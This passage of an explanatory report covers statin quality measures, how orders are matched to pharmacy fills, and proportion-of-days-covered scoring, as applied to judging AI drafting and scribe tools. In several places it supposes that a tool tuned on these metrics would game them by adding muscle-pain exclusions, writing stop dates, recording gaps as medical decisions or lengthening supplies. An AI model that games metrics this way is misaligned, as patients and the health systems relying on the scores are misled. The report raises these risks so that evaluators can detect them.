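Excluding patients can raise the score substantially. If 600 of 1,000 patients fill a statin, the score is 60%. If 100 of the other 400 then get a muscle pain code and are excluded, the score rises to 600 out of 900, or 66.7%, though no more patients have filled a statin. When the score is *r*, excluding one patient without a fill raises it by about *r* times as much as one new fill would. An exclusion therefore has about three-fifths of the effect of a new fill when the score is 60%, and about nine-tenths when it is 90%. Adding a code also takes much less work than persuading a reluctant patient to fill a statin.

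Removing a patient who fills a statin lowers the score slightly, so a tool tuned on SPC-E would tend to find muscle pain in patients without fills. Honest coding could produce the same pattern, because people whose muscles hurt often stop taking statins. Pharmacy records contain nothing to check a diagnosis of ordinary muscle pain against. They are more useful for a separate exclusion, for muscle pain that a statin caused at any time in the patient's life. A patient with that code should normally have at least one old statin fill, unless they used samples or paid cash.

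Insurers encourage clinicians to record exclusions. UnitedHealthcare asks for a claim with the relevant code every year. Blue Cross Blue Shield of Michigan tells clinicians to document side effects and work out whether they qualify, and Martin's Point's *Statin therapy for patients with diabetes (SPD) exclusions* (2026) includes a similar reminder. This is reasonable, since a patient who can't tolerate statins shouldn't count against anyone. UnitedHealthcare and the Michigan insurer also suggest trying a lower dose or a different statin. But a coding tool that follows the same advice could easily flag every ache as a possible exclusion.

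Documentation can also raise the CMS347 rate without any change in treatment. Recording a statin allergy, muscle symptoms attributed to a statin, or a medical reason for not prescribing one removes an untreated patient from the denominator. A missing entry can also raise the rate, because some patients qualify only through a 10-year risk score in a coded field and never enter the denominator if nobody records that score.

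Statin Use in Persons with Diabetes (SUPD), a fill-based measure that remains in the Star Ratings, is somewhat better protected. The insurer Fidelis Care's *Spring 2026 Provider Bulletin* (2026) includes more serious muscle disorders in its example exclusion codes for SUPD, but not ordinary muscle pain. From 2026, the measure also makes an exception for patients who take certain other cholesterol drugs instead of a statin, but this requires a pharmacy claim for one of those drugs, and a note about side effects is not enough. CMS tested the change on 2024 data, and PQA reports that rates rose by only about 0.57 percentage points in Medicare plans that combine medical and drug cover. The exception does not help patients who can't tolerate a statin and take no substitute. Some commenters asked CMS for broader exceptions, and it promised to look into them.

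### The case for counting orders

An advantage of order-based measures is that they don't penalize doctors when patients leave prescriptions unfilled. A doctor can recommend a statin, explain it and send the prescription, but can't make the patient pay for it or collect it. If a clinic's patients are poor, a fill-based score may mostly reflect what they can afford. Doctors do have some influence over whether prescriptions get filled, which weakens this argument somewhat. For example, they can choose a cheap generic or prescribe 90 days at a time.

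Coverage is a stronger argument for counting orders. SPC-E requires two years of insurance and, at UnitedHealthcare, a fill on the member's card. Patients without insurance are left out of the measure, and an insured patient who pays cash because it's cheaper looks untreated. CMS347 includes both, because a patient with a qualifying visit can enter the denominator regardless of who pays. An order also appears in the EHR as soon as the doctor signs it, which helps a clinic find untreated patients this month.

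NCQA uses both approaches for diabetes. Its health plan measure, SPD-E, counts members who were dispensed a statin, while its Diabetes Recognition Program for clinicians has added a measure called Statin Therapy Prescription. This division makes sense when a clinician decides what to enter, but it works badly for judging a tool that drafts the entries, because the tool would produce the evidence for its own score. A health system could keep using CMS347 for its doctors and also check fills for the same patients before deciding whether the tool is worth paying for.

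## Matching orders to fills, and how often they disagree

Before a health system can compare orders with fills for the same patients, it has to work out which fill belongs to which order. Fill records, like claims, usually don't include the clinic's order number.

Michaels and Pourian tried to find out how many of the antibiotic prescriptions written for children at UCSF had been filled by pharmacies. Their EHR vendor suggested a field for linking orders to fills, but it was unusable because the order number the EHR sends out doesn't match the pharmacy's prescription number. They couldn't find the original order number anywhere in the dispensing data. A hospital's inpatient pharmacy will probably use the same order number as the EHR. For outside pharmacies, the link has to be inferred from a matching patient, drug and pharmacy, and a plausible date.

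### The procedure at UCSF

The test case was 3,404 antibiotic orders for children with ear infections, from clinic and emergency department visits between January 2021 and January 2024. It is an easy case in one respect. Michaels and Pourian left out "watch and wait" prescriptions, which parents fill only if the child doesn't get better, so all the remaining drugs were for immediate use. In outline, the procedure is:

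1. Extract the orders, one row per order, so that a child with three infections contributes three rows.
2. Find the outside fills for the same patient, using the EHR's own patient number.
3. Keep the fills from the pharmacy that the clinic sent the order to, going by its phone number or identifier.
4. Keep the fills for the same drug. The order has a Generic Control Number, a commercial code shared by brand-name and generic versions. The fill has a National Drug Code instead, so the software looks up the generic code that goes with it.
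5. Keep the fills dated no more than 14 days after the order.
6. Merge rows that describe the same fill.
7. Check that each pharmacy in the data reports fills at all.

UCSF can't inspect part of the patient matching, because the EHR and the medication history networks use proprietary methods to match fills to patients before the data reach the researchers. If a network fails to match a patient, perhaps because of a changed surname, the fill record never arrives and the order looks unfilled.

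Matching uses the pharmacy's phone number because pharmacies change owners. When that happens, the identifier in the EHR may no longer agree with the one in the dispensing data, but the phone number usually stays the same. However, if a match requires the same pharmacy, a family that moves the prescription to a branch across town will probably look as if they never filled it.

The drug comparison is deliberately loose. Pharmacies routinely substitute generics, a child who has learned to swallow tablets may get those instead of the liquid, and the strength may depend on what the pharmacy has in stock. Michaels and Pourian recommend matching on a generic code or name so that these still count as fills. However, this can hide errors in AI-drafted orders. Suppose a tool drafts 40 mg of atorvastatin instead of 20 mg, the pharmacist phones to query it, and the patient goes home with 20 mg. Matching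 on the drug's name alone would count the order as filled and correct. Comparing the strengths within each matched pair would reveal the difference.

The procedure doesn't match on the prescriber, although fills often include the prescriber's national identification number. UCSF has many trainees, and the doctor who orders the drug is often not the one assigned to the visit. If the pharmacy calls with a question, whoever answers may be listed as the prescriber on the new prescription. In a clinic without trainees, adding the prescriber would make the match safer.

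Orders can have duplicates too. *Linkage of primary care prescribing records and pharmacy dispensing Records*, a study of asthma medicines in Salford, England, started with 88,916 prescribing records, of which 12,236 were duplicates, compared with only 406 of the 64,471 dispensing records. If the researchers had kept the duplicate prescriptions, the share with a matching fill would have dropped from 69.5% to about 60%. A tool that drafts the same order twice could look unreliable for the same reason, even if the patient collected the medicine.

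The last step is needed because if a pharmacy never sends data, all its customers appear never to fill their prescriptions. Of the 307 pharmacies in the UCSF data, 302 had returned at least one fill. This is a weak test, since a single record for any patient and any drug in three years was enough to pass. Michaels and Pourian also suggest checking each pharmacy's first and last fill dates and its total number of fills, which would reveal a pharmacy that stopped reporting halfway through.

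They read a sample of matched pairs to confirm that the doctor's note, the order and the dispensed product agreed, but they give no error rate, so the number of wrong matches among their results is unknown. Measuring it properly would require access to the pharmacies' systems as well as the EHR.

### When a fill reaches the EHR

A good matching rule can't find a fill that isn't in the EHR yet, and UCSF's EHR requests fills only after a triggering event such as an appointment. Michaels and Pourian show the effect with an example that takes up most of a week:

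- **Monday:** An emergency department orders amoxicillin, and a pharmacy fills it the same day. That evening the EHR shows no fill, because nothing has prompted it to ask.
- **Tuesday:** The patient has an appointment about a different medicine. The EHR sent its request the night before, in preparation, so Monday's fill now appears.
- **Thursday:** The patient sees another clinician. The EHR asks again and stores Monday's fill a second time.

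The order would have looked unfilled on Monday evening, and counting rows on Friday would have given two fills. Merging the rows removes the duplicate. The missing fill is harder to resolve, because an order for a patient who never comes back looks the same as one that nobody filled.

UCSF therefore kept only patients with a triggering event within 365 days of the visit, which is also how far back each request reaches. This rule still has a small gap, because an appointment on the day after the visit satisfies it, but the request for that appointment can't retrieve a fill on day five. Requiring a triggering event after the 14 days would close the gap.

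The EHR at Duke University's health system in North Carolina has the same limitation. It updates a patient's fills only when someone schedules a visit (Goldstein, 2025, *Linking Electronic Health Record Prescribing Data and Pharmacy Dispensing Records*). The Duke team studied psychotropic drugs (medicines for mental health conditions, mostly antidepressants) in patients under 18. Of the 4,892 patients who had a prescription in 2021, the team excluded 1,103 (22.5%) because they had no visit in 2022.

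These exclusions probably inflate the fill rates. At Duke, 75.5% of the children who filled their prescription saw the same prescriber again within 90 days, compared with 44.3% of those who didn't. Goldstein's team couldn't tell whether taking the medicine leads families to come back or whether the families who come back are more engaged. Either way, patients who drop out of the data are likely to have left more prescriptions unfilled than those who stay.

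The requirement also limits which AI-drafted orders this method can check, because it excludes patients who visit an emergency department once and get the rest of their care elsewhere. Michaels and Pourian acknowledge that the method suits such patients poorly, although 59% of the orders they studied came from emergency visits.

### How long to wait

An order has no fill until someone collects or at least requests the medicine, so every study needs a cutoff for how long after the order a fill still counts. UCSF's cutoff is 14 days because an ear infection should clear up within two weeks, and an antibiotic that a family picks up later is probably for a new infection.

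The Duke team used its data to choose the time limit for matching a prescription to a fill. It took 1,254 children with a new psychotropic prescription, meaning no prescription or fill for such a drug in the previous 12 months. It then looked for the nearest later fill of the same drug, with no time limit at first, and plotted how many children had filled their prescription by each day. The curve flattened at about 30 days, so the team set the limit there.

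Of the 1,040 children who had a fill at any point, 844 (81.2%) had it on the day of the visit and 950 within a week. By day 30 the number was 976, and the remaining 64 came later. The choice of window changes the result considerably:

| Time allowed for a fill | Orders counted as unfilled |
| --- | --- |
| Same day | 32.7% |
| 7 days | 24.2% |
| 30 days (Duke's choice) | 22.2% |
| No limit | 17.1% |

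The 17.1% may not be the most accurate figure, because some of the 64 late fills may belong to a second prescription that a doctor wrote a few months later. Goldstein's team matched only one prescription per patient and warns that when a patient has several on different dates, the same fill could be matched to more than one.

A patient on a long-term medicine such as atorvastatin collects it every month or every three months, whether or not there is a new order. If an AI tool drafts an unnecessary new order for the same drug, the next routine refill can fall within a 30-day window and appear to confirm it. The Duke study avoided this problem by including only new prescriptions. A check on renewals would need to match more than the drug and fill date. For example, it could use the date the prescription was written and the fill number, which are both on the pharmacy's claim.

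A much shorter window would be enough for antibiotics. *Assessing insurance claims as a measure for outpatient antimicrobial stewardship* compared claims for children's antibiotics with the medical record and found that patients picked up 97.5% of the prescriptions on the day of the visit or the day after.

The matching rules also differ in other ways. *Real-Time Prescription Benefit Tool Availability and Prescription Medication Fill Rates*, an analysis of a trial at NYU Langone Health in New York, included the prescriber as a matching criterion, where UCSF included the pharmacy. The researchers repeated the match with the pharmacy added and with shorter windows to see whether their results depended on the rule.

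| | UCSF | Duke | NYU Langone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drug | Same generic code | A product with the same ingredient, strength and form | Same medication |
| Pharmacy | Required | Not required | Required only in a repeat analysis |
| Prescriber | Not required | Not required | Required |
| Window | 14 days after the order | 30 days after the order | 28 days either side; 14 days and 1 day in repeat analyses |

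Duke's rule is stricter than UCSF's about which product counts as a match. If the doctor orders 20 mg tablets and the pharmacy supplies twice as many 10 mg tablets, UCSF's rule is meant to allow the change, but Duke's would probably miss the fill. However, Duke accepts a fill from any pharmacy. The two rules could therefore give different unfilled rates for the same orders, even if patients behaved identically. Anyone comparing a clinic before and after it adopts an AI tool should use the same matching rule for both periods, and should repeat the comparison with at least one other rule.

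### UCSF's results by pharmacy

Of the 3,404 orders at UCSF, 2,616 (76.9%) had a matching fill. DrFirst alone supplied the record for 2,345 of them, Surescripts alone for 57, and both for 214. The difference reflects UCSF's contracts, which make DrFirst the main supplier and Surescripts the backup, not how much each network covers. A check that uses only part of the data can miss most of the fills. With the Surescripts rows alone, UCSF would have found fills for 8% of the orders.

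The rate also varied by pharmacy. The large chains, Walgreens and CVS, had fills for 82.4% and 81.9% of the orders they received. A mixed group of smaller pharmacies had fills for 49.3% of 71 orders. Costco and Kaiser together had fills for 3 of 14 orders, but 14 orders are too few to say much about either pharmacy.

UCSF's on-site pharmacy had recorded fills for only 67.5% of its 994 orders, which is surprising because a hospital would be expected to have its best data about its own pharmacy. During the study, the pharmacy changed from a Walgreens operation to one managed by UCSF, and its contracts and data connections changed too. Michaels and Pourian think that some fills never reached the EHR and that families there were no less likely to pick up their antibiotics.

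That explanation is plausible, but it weakens another of their conclusions. Because more than 98% of the pharmacies report data, they argue that the 23.1% of orders without a fill were probably never dispensed. The on-site pharmacy also reports data, but by their own account its data are incomplete. The other pharmacies had fills for 1,945 of 2,410 orders, or 80.7%. If the on-site pharmacy filled orders at the same rate and had reported every fill, about 130 more orders would have had a match, or one in six of the 788 without one. This estimate is rough because the families who use the on-site pharmacy may differ from those who use the others. Still, a clinic that introduced an AI tool in the same month as such a changeover could easily blame the tool for a drop in recorded fills caused by the data connection.

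### Fills without an order

The opposite mismatch, a fill with no order in the EHR, is very common when patients get care from more than one organisation. In *Assessing the quality of electronic health record data*, Lee, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the University of Florida's EHR with Medicare claims from 2013 to 2020 for people aged 65 and over with type 2 diabetes, an average of 12,895 patients a year.

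They asked two different questions about each class of diabetes drug. Among patients with a claim for the drug that year, how many also had it in the EHR? And among patients with the drug in the EHR, how many also had a claim? They then repeated the second question for new use, which they defined as use with no record of the drug in the year before. These are the averages for four of the six classes:

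| Drug class | Patients with a claim who also had an EHR record | Patients with an EHR record who also had a claim | Patients new to the drug in the EHR who were also new in claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Metformin | 56.5% | 88.2% | 34.1% |
| Sulfonylureas | 54.6% | 89.6% | 46.8% |
| Thiazolidinediones | 58.0% | 84.6% | 63.7% |
| DPP-4 inhibitors | 63.4% | 72.1% | 53.4% |

For each of the six classes, the EHR recorded between 53.7% and 63.4% of the drug use that appears in claims. More than four in ten patients who filled metformin had no metformin in the university's EHR that year. Many of the missing entries are probably prescriptions from family doctors elsewhere. Lee and colleagues didn't restrict the comparison to people who got most of their care from the university, and the EHR contained only 38.3% of these patients' medical encounters.

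When the EHR did list metformin, a claim confirmed it for 88% of patients. The other 12% may have left the prescription unfilled, paid cash, or had an out-of-date entry. The 88% slightly overstates agreement because Lee and colleagues linked the two sources by person, not by prescription. A patient who never filled the university's prescription but filled one from another doctor would count as agreement.

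The 34% for new use looks much worse, but a good part of it could come from how new use is defined. Suppose a woman has taken metformin since 2011 on her family doctor's prescription. In 2017 she first sees a specialist at the university, and the clinic records the drug. The EHR now shows her as a new metformin user, while the claims show six years of fills. The EHR is right that she takes metformin and wrong only about when she started. Lee and colleagues suggest that looking back further than one year would reduce this kind of error. They also mention unfilled prescriptions and incomplete medication lists as possible causes, but the study can't separate these.

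An AI scribe could make the same pattern more common by correctly recording medicines that other doctors prescribed and the clinic used to miss. The EHR would then show many apparent new starts without matching new prescriptions.

Fills without a matching order are much rarer when the comparison starts with the clinic's own prescribers. The antibiotic study took claims for children who had seen 82 family doctors, paediatricians and other prescribers in one network, and searched the network's records for each prescription. It compared 326 prescriptions and found only two claims with no prescription in the record. In one of the two, the child had recently had a visit for ear pain, but the visit record contained no antibiotic. Starting from the clinic's own prescribers removes most outside care, so a fill without an order is unusual enough to be worth investigating, whereas looking into each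 one in the Florida data would be hopeless.

When orders were paired with fills, the name of the antibiotic agreed in more than 90% of the pairs, but the duration of treatment agreed less often, and the researchers could not explain the differences. This is a problem for checking AI-drafted orders, because duration is one of the things an AI tool might get wrong.

The direction of the mismatch can also depend on the stage of treatment. Young, Dasgupta and colleagues, in *Considerations for Observational Study Design* (2022), followed 11,128 Medicare patients who had surgery at a large academic health system in the southeastern United States. In the six months before surgery, 44.1% of patients had an opioid claim but only 34.4% had an opioid order in the system's EHR, presumably because their regular doctors worked elsewhere. On the day they went home, more patients had an order (59.6%) than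 a claim (45.5%). Claims again showed more use over the next three months, when 10.4% of patients met the definition of prolonged opioid use in claims and 4.3% met it in the EHR.

At each of these stages, more than half of the patients with any evidence of opioid use had that evidence in only one of the two sources. The figure for the day of discharge overstates the problem somewhat, because Young and colleagues counted only fills from that day. A patient who picked up the tablets the next morning would be counted as having an order but no claim.

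### Orders without a fill

Some patients never fill a newly prescribed medicine, which researchers call primary nonadherence. Estimates of the rate depend heavily on how researchers ask. Young and colleagues cite a 2004 survey in which 4.4% of Medicare patients said they had chosen not to fill a prescription because of the cost, doubts about whether they needed it, or fear of a reaction. They also cite a more recent meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier studies) in which the rate was 14.6% for chronic disease medicines. The survey figure is probably too low, because people may forget an unfilled prescription or prefer not to mention it.

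Studies that match orders to fills generally find higher rates, partly because they can't separate primary nonadherence from missing data. For example, in *Congruence of opioid prescriptions and dispensing using electronic records and claims data*, Nataraj, Zhang and colleagues (2021) checked whether patients with an opioid prescription in their medical record filled it within 90 days, and did the same for two other groups of controlled drugs. The patients were aged 18 to 64 and continuously insured, so lapses in cover don't explain the results.

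| Orders | Time allowed | No recorded fill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stimulants, adults | 90 days | 17% |
| New psychotropic drugs, under-18s (Duke) | 30 days | 22.2% |
| Antibiotics for ear infections, children (UCSF) | 14 days | 23.1% |
| Opioids, adults | 90 days | 34% |
| Benzodiazepines, adults | 90 days | 36% |

The opioid figure comes from 95,690 prescriptions, of which 62,766 had a claim. Nataraj's team mainly wanted to warn researchers who use claims to measure how much doctors prescribe, since they would miss up to a third of opioid prescribing in these data. The missing claims also affect checks on medication records, because a genuine opioid order has about a one in three chance of having no claim.

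Part of the gap between the drugs may come from how people use them. Many patients take stimulants every day for attention deficit disorder and would notice running out, whereas doctors often prescribe opioids and benzodiazepines for use only if needed. A patient whose pain is tolerable may never go to the pharmacy. Young and colleagues list other reasons patients give for not filling opioid prescriptions, including fear of dependence, worries about managing daily activities, and objections from family. Some patients also pay cash, although state monitoring databases should still record those fills.

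Goldstein's team looked more closely at who doesn't fill. Age and race made little difference at Duke. Other characteristics made a large one:

- **Insurance:** 28% of children with public insurance had no fill within 30 days, compared with 17% of those with private insurance.
- **Diagnosis:** The rate was 15% for children with an anxiety diagnosis and 31% for the rest.
- **Type of drug:** It was 20% for SSRIs, the most common antidepressants, and 34% for other psychotropic drugs.
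- **Prescriber:** It was 20% for primary care, 16% for psychiatry and 42% for other specialties.
- **Severity:** Among children with a recent score on a standard depression questionnaire, it was 14% for those with severe symptoms and 29% for those with the lowest scores.

Children without a fill also tended to live in poorer neighbourhoods, and fewer of them had been to a routine check-up in 2020. Given one child with a fill and one without, a statistical model that used this kind of information would correctly identify which was which about 82% of the time.

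Low-income patients don't always have low fill rates, though. In *Development of an Algorithm to Link Electronic Health Record Prescriptions*, Hoopes, Angier and colleagues (2018) matched orders to claims for low-income patients with diabetes and found that pharmacies had dispensed most of their long-term medicines, at rates similar to those in other populations. The decision to fill a prescription may be different for an adult who has had diabetes for years than for a family considering whether to start a child on an antidepressant.

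Differences between prescribers matter especially for AI tools because clinics often introduce a tool in one department first. If a health system tried an order-drafting tool in its specialty clinics and compared the results with primary care, Duke's figures suggest that the tool's orders could go unfilled twice as often, even if every order was exactly what the doctor wanted.

Goldstein's team notes that some of the children may have used a pharmacy that doesn't report to Surescripts or paid out of pocket, and that some fills may exist but have failed to match. At UCSF, missing data from the on-site pharmacy account for an unknown part of the total. So neither study measures primary nonadherence exactly, but both give a realistic idea of what a health system would see if it ran the same check on its own records. Roughly a fifth to a quarter of new orders in these two cohorts had no recorded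 fill. Families' ordinary decisions and gaps in the data are enough to explain a rate like this without any AI error, and all of Duke's prescriptions date from 2021, before AI scribes were in wide use. A clinic that finds no fill for 22% of its AI-drafted orders therefore can't tell whether anything is wrong until it knows the rate for similar orders that doctors wrote themselves.

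## Proportion of days covered: how adherence is calculated from fills

A matched fill shows that a pharmacy prepared a medicine once. A statin only helps if the patient keeps taking it, so health plans and researchers also look at whether the fills continue. The usual measure in the United States is the proportion of days covered (PDC), which is the share of days in a period on which a patient had medicine available, judged by fills:

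PDC = (days covered by fills ÷ days in the treatment period) × 100

The Pharmacy Quality Alliance (PQA) maintains the version of proportion of days covered that CMS adapts for the Medicare Star Ratings. PQA's *Endorsement Consideration* (2022) gives the rules for statins, diabetes drugs other than insulin, and RAS antagonists (blood pressure drugs such as lisinopril and losartan).

### From fills to a score

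For statins, a health plan's score comes from these steps:

1. Find the members aged 18 or over who had at least two statin claims on different dates in the year. Only paid claims count, and reversed ones don't.
2. Set each person's treatment period. It starts on the date of the first statin fill in the year and ends on 31 December, or earlier if the person dies or leaves the plan. Drop anyone whose period is shorter than 91 days.
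3. Drop anyone who had more than a single one-day gap in insurance during that period, was in hospice care, or had end-stage kidney disease.
4. Put the fills on a calendar. Each one covers as many days as its days' supply, starting on the date of the fill.
5. If two fills of the same drug overlap, move the later one so that it starts the day after the earlier one runs out.
6. Count the days with at least one statin available, and divide by the length of the treatment period.
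7. Count the person as adherent if the result is 80% or more. The plan's score is the share of people who reach 80%.

Because of the last step, a plan score of 83% means that 83% of eligible members were at or above the threshold, not that the average member had a statin on 83% of days. Members at 79% and 10% both count as below the threshold.

Step 5 accounts for patients who collect a refill before they run out, which happens often. Suppose a patient fills 30 tablets on 1 March and another 30 on 25 March. The first supply lasts until 30 March, so the second is moved to start on 31 March and lasts until 29 April. Without the move, the count would miss six days of tablets. If the patient instead switches from atorvastatin to rosuvastatin, the second supply is not moved and the overlapping days count once, because the doctor presumably wanted the patient to stop the first drug.

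The same step causes errors when records are duplicated, as in UCSF's EHR. If nobody removes the copy, the calculation treats it as an early refill, moves its start date to when the first supply runs out, and credits the patient with another 30 days of coverage.

The other two groups each have one extra exclusion. A single insulin claim excludes a patient from the diabetes measure, and a claim for the heart failure drug sacubitril/valsartan (Entresto) excludes a patient from the RAS antagonist measure.

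### A patient who starts on 1 March

A hypothetical patient has his first statin fill of the year on 1 March. He stays in the plan, so his treatment period runs to 31 December and lasts 306 days. The table shows two ways his year could go, assuming each supply runs out before the year ends.

| | Eight 30-day fills | Three 90-day fills |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Days covered | 240 | 270 |
| Days not covered | 66 | 36 |
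| PDC | 78.4% | 88.2% |
| Counts as adherent | No | Yes |

He needs 245 covered days to pass, so eight fills leave him five days short. If he has run out and collects a ninth supply on 27 December, the last five days of the year count and he passes with 80.07%. If he collects it on 28 December, he fails with 79.74%, although his treatment is practically the same.

Neither column shows whether the patient took any tablets. The patient with three fills could have put the last bottle in a cupboard in October and taken none of it. He also had to return to the pharmacy only twice, while the patient with eight fills had to return seven times and could have been late each time. Longer supplies may well help people keep taking a medicine, but they also raise PDC when people take no more of it than before. An AI tool that drafts orders for 90 tablets where doctors used to write 30 could therefore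 improve PDC without changing how much medicine patients take.

An older measure, the medication possession ratio, adds up the days' supply of all fills and divides the total by the days in the period. It gives the same answers as PDC for the patient above, because none of his supplies overlap or run past the end of the year. The two measures differ when supplies do overlap. Eleven 30-day fills in 306 days give a possession ratio of 108%, while PDC can't exceed 100%. The possession ratio can also count the same day twice when a patient switches drugs. Researchers define the ratio in several ways, and some cap it at 100%.

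### Patients who never enter the calculation

The two-fill rule excludes anyone who never fills a prescription or who fills it once and stops. At Duke, roughly a fifth of the children with a new psychotropic prescription never filled it.

Leaving out patients with fewer than two fills can raise the adherence score considerably. Suppose doctors order a statin for 100 new patients. Twenty never fill it, 15 fill it once, and 65 fill it at least twice, of whom 52 reach 80% of days covered. The adherence score is 52 out of 65, or 80%, but only 52 of the 100 patients got the steady supply their doctors intended.

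The rule also produces odd results in some cases. A patient who collects one 90-day supply and then quits is left out, while one who collects two 30-day supplies and then quits counts as non-adherent, despite having had less medicine. A tool that helps persuade reluctant patients to start a statin could lower the score, because some of them will fill it twice and then quit.

Gaps at the start of the year aren't counted either. If our patient has taken atorvastatin since 2021 but ran out in December and didn't return until 1 March, his treatment period begins on 1 March, so the denominator leaves out the two months without tablets. The measure excludes patients who first fill a statin in November, because fewer than 91 days remain in the year.

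These omissions are serious for someone checking a tool's orders. False or unwanted orders that nobody fills don't affect PDC, whether a tool drafts ten of them or a thousand.

### Medicines stopped on medical advice

A patient who stops a statin on a doctor's advice looks the same in claims data as one who stops on their own. Clover Health, a Medicare insurer, argued with CMS about such patients for much of 2025 and then sued. The correspondence is in Clover Insurance Company's *Plaintiff's Notice of Filing of Administrative Record* (2026).

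A cardiologist prescribed Jardiance to a Clover member for heart failure. Jardiance is also a diabetes drug, so two fills put the member in the diabetes adherence measure even though they didn't have diabetes. The cardiologist then switched the member to Entresto, the Jardiance fills stopped, and the member looked nonadherent. The Entresto claim would have removed the member from the blood pressure measure, but not from the diabetes one. Clover asked CMS whether it could exclude the member. CMS replied that the method "does not account for discontinuation of medications" and referred Clover to PQA.

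In April 2025, Clover raised the cases of 91 members who had switched from statins to PCSK9 inhibitors, injectable drugs that also lower cholesterol. According to PQS's *Medication Adherence for Cholesterol (Statins)*, neither these drugs nor ezetimibe, another alternative, count as coverage. A patient whose doctor steps up treatment can therefore fail the statin adherence measure.

By May the list had grown to 733 members whose doctors, according to Clover, had told them not to take the drug: 293 for statins, 218 for diabetes drugs and 222 for RAS antagonists. In its later appeal, Clover also mentioned dose reductions that did not appear in the pharmacy claims. If a doctor tells a patient to take half a tablet a day and nobody changes the prescription, a 30-day fill lasts 60 days. A patient who follows that advice exactly has a PDC of about 50%.

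CMS refused to remove the members. Part of its answer was procedural, since it can't change a measure after the year is over, but it also defended the method:

- **The effect is temporary.** A patient who stops a drug has no fills the next year and drops out of the measure. This is true of each patient, but other patients stop every year, so the plan always has some.
- **The threshold leaves room.** CMS doesn't expect 100%. That helps a patient who pauses for a few weeks. It doesn't help one who stops in summer, because someone who starts on 1 March and never misses a day has to continue until 31 October to reach 80%.
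- **Every plan has such patients.** CMS awards stars by comparing plans with each other, so a problem they all share should mostly cancel out. This is a better argument, although it depends on doctors stopping these drugs at similar rates in every plan.
- **Nobody has reliable data on stopping.** CMS has no standard record of it, and plans that cover only drugs can't see medical records at all. If plans could submit notes as evidence, they might game the measure, or encourage doctors to stop useful drugs for patients who take them irregularly.

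The last point is the most persuasive, because a drafting tool could write such notes, just as it could add the muscle pain codes that SPC-E accepts. In Clover's own projections, including the disputed members lowered its score from 83.5% to 81.8% for statins, from 85.5% to 84.5% for diabetes drugs, and from 86.1% to 85.5% for RAS antagonists. If all the disputed members in the statin measure were below the threshold, excluding only about 2% of the measure's members was enough to raise the score by 1.7 points.

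CMS's contractor, Acumen, applied the same caution to hospice care. Clover asked it to exclude at least 56 members because of a diagnosis code. Acumen replied that the code was for palliative care, which isn't an exclusion, and that hospice status comes from Medicare's coverage dates. A documentation tool can't easily influence those dates. The kidney disease exclusion is less secure, because PQA's rules accept a diagnosis on a single claim.

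So Clover is probably right that the measure misclassifies some well-treated patients, and CMS has a good reason for not letting clinical notes correct it. Anyone using PDC to check an EHR therefore can't tell which record is wrong when a low figure appears alongside a note about stopping the drug.

### Weight in the Star Ratings

In May 2026 a federal judge in Georgia ruled that CMS had wrongly used 20 measures in Clover's 2026 rating. A law firm's summary (Mintz, 2026) lists the adherence measures among them. According to Fierce Healthcare's *CMS appeals court decision behind 2026 MA star ratings recalculations*, the judge rejected ten measures because CMS had no authority to use their data sources, and the other ten because it had skipped the required rulemaking. Neither reason depends on how a measure should treat patients who stop a drug on medical advice.

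The government has appealed. Meanwhile, CMS gave most of Clover's members' plans five stars for 2027, in ratings that left out the 20 measures. Clover said those plans would have had 4.5 stars with the measures included, according to Asianet Newsable's *HUM Stock Soars, ALHC Sinks As CMS Star Ratings Redraw 2028 Bonuses*.

The measures remain in the general 2027 ratings, which CMS published on 8 October 2026 using fills from 2025, as PQA notes. CMS's *2027 Star Ratings Measures and Weights* gives each of the three adherence measures a weight of 3. Together they make up 9 of the 28 points of weight, or nearly a third, in a drug-only plan's rating. Statin Use in Persons with Diabetes, which needs just one statin fill, has a weight of 1.

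The weights differ because CMS classifies adherence as an "intermediate outcome", like controlled blood pressure, and a single statin fill as a "process". The National Quality Forum (NQF), which reviews and endorses quality measures, classified PDC as a process measure in its *Measure Worksheet*. NQF's label seems more accurate, because a series of fills, unlike a blood pressure reading, doesn't measure the patient's physical condition.

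Some evidence links higher PDC to better health. One study that NQF considered found 23% fewer ischaemic strokes among patients with a statin PDC of at least 80%. But people who refill on time may also exercise more, smoke less or have an easier life, so the statins may not explain the whole difference. One committee member agreed that adherence is good but thought it "a stretch" to assume that measuring it this way leads to similar outcomes.

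The average statin adherence score of Medicare plans with medical and drug coverage rose from 74.0% in 2013 to 80.2% in 2017. More patients may have been taking their statins, or plans may have become better at arranging long supplies and automatic refills, but the scores can't be used to tell these explanations apart.

Starting with the 2028 ratings, which use fills from 2026, CMS will adjust the adherence scores for sociodemographic differences between plans' members, according to PQA. In NQF's review, members with low-income subsidies, younger members and those who qualified for Medicare through disability were less likely to be adherent. Without the adjustment, a plan with many such members can get a low score even if it serves them well.

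CMS will also stop correcting for stays in hospitals and nursing facilities, according to RxAnte's *CMS Announces Changes for the Star Rating Program*. Patients usually get their tablets from the facility during a stay, so their own supply lasts longer and they refill later. Without the correction, that delay can look like a gap in treatment.

The weights will change as well. The vendor AnewHealth expects each adjusted measure to have a weight of 1 in the 2028 ratings, and Cotiviti reports a return to 3 for measurement year 2027, which is used for the 2029 ratings. A plan's published scores before and after 2026 will be calculated differently, so recalculating both years from the fills with one set of rules would be a safer way to compare them.

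### Adding the order date

The standard calculation begins with a fill. A health system that has both orders and fills can begin with the order instead, and end the period when the doctor stops the drug. The same fills then give quite different results:

| Patient | Fills only | With order dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doctor orders a statin on 15 January; patient collects three 90-day supplies from 1 March | 270 of 306 days: 88.2% | 270 of 351 days: 76.9% |
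| Doctor orders it on 1 March; patient never fills it | Left out | 0% |
| Doctor orders it on 1 March; patient collects one 30-day supply that day | Left out | 30 of 306 days: 9.8% |
| Patient collects six 30-day supplies from 1 March; doctor stops the drug on 31 August | 180 of 306 days: 58.8% | 180 of 184 days: 97.8% |

The second column is closer to what most people mean by adherence. It includes the weeks before the patient first went to the pharmacy, counts people who never went, and doesn't penalize the last patient for following advice. It is often the better choice for studying how patients behave.

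This version of PDC has a drawback for judging an AI tool, because the dates come from the EHR and the tool may have written them. A false order adds a patient with 0%, which makes the tool look worse, but a false stop date makes it look better. If the last patient had stopped taking the statin on their own in August and an AI scribe recorded that the doctor had stopped it, the result would still be 97.8%. A tool tuned on this version of PDC would score better if it recorded gaps in treatment as medical decisions.

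A health system could calculate both versions before and after it installs a tool. If only the version that uses order dates improves, someone should read a sample of the new stop dates and ask the patients about them.

### Pharmacy data compared with claims

PDC also depends on which fill records are available. Insurers use their own claims, while a clinic can use the fill history in its EHR.

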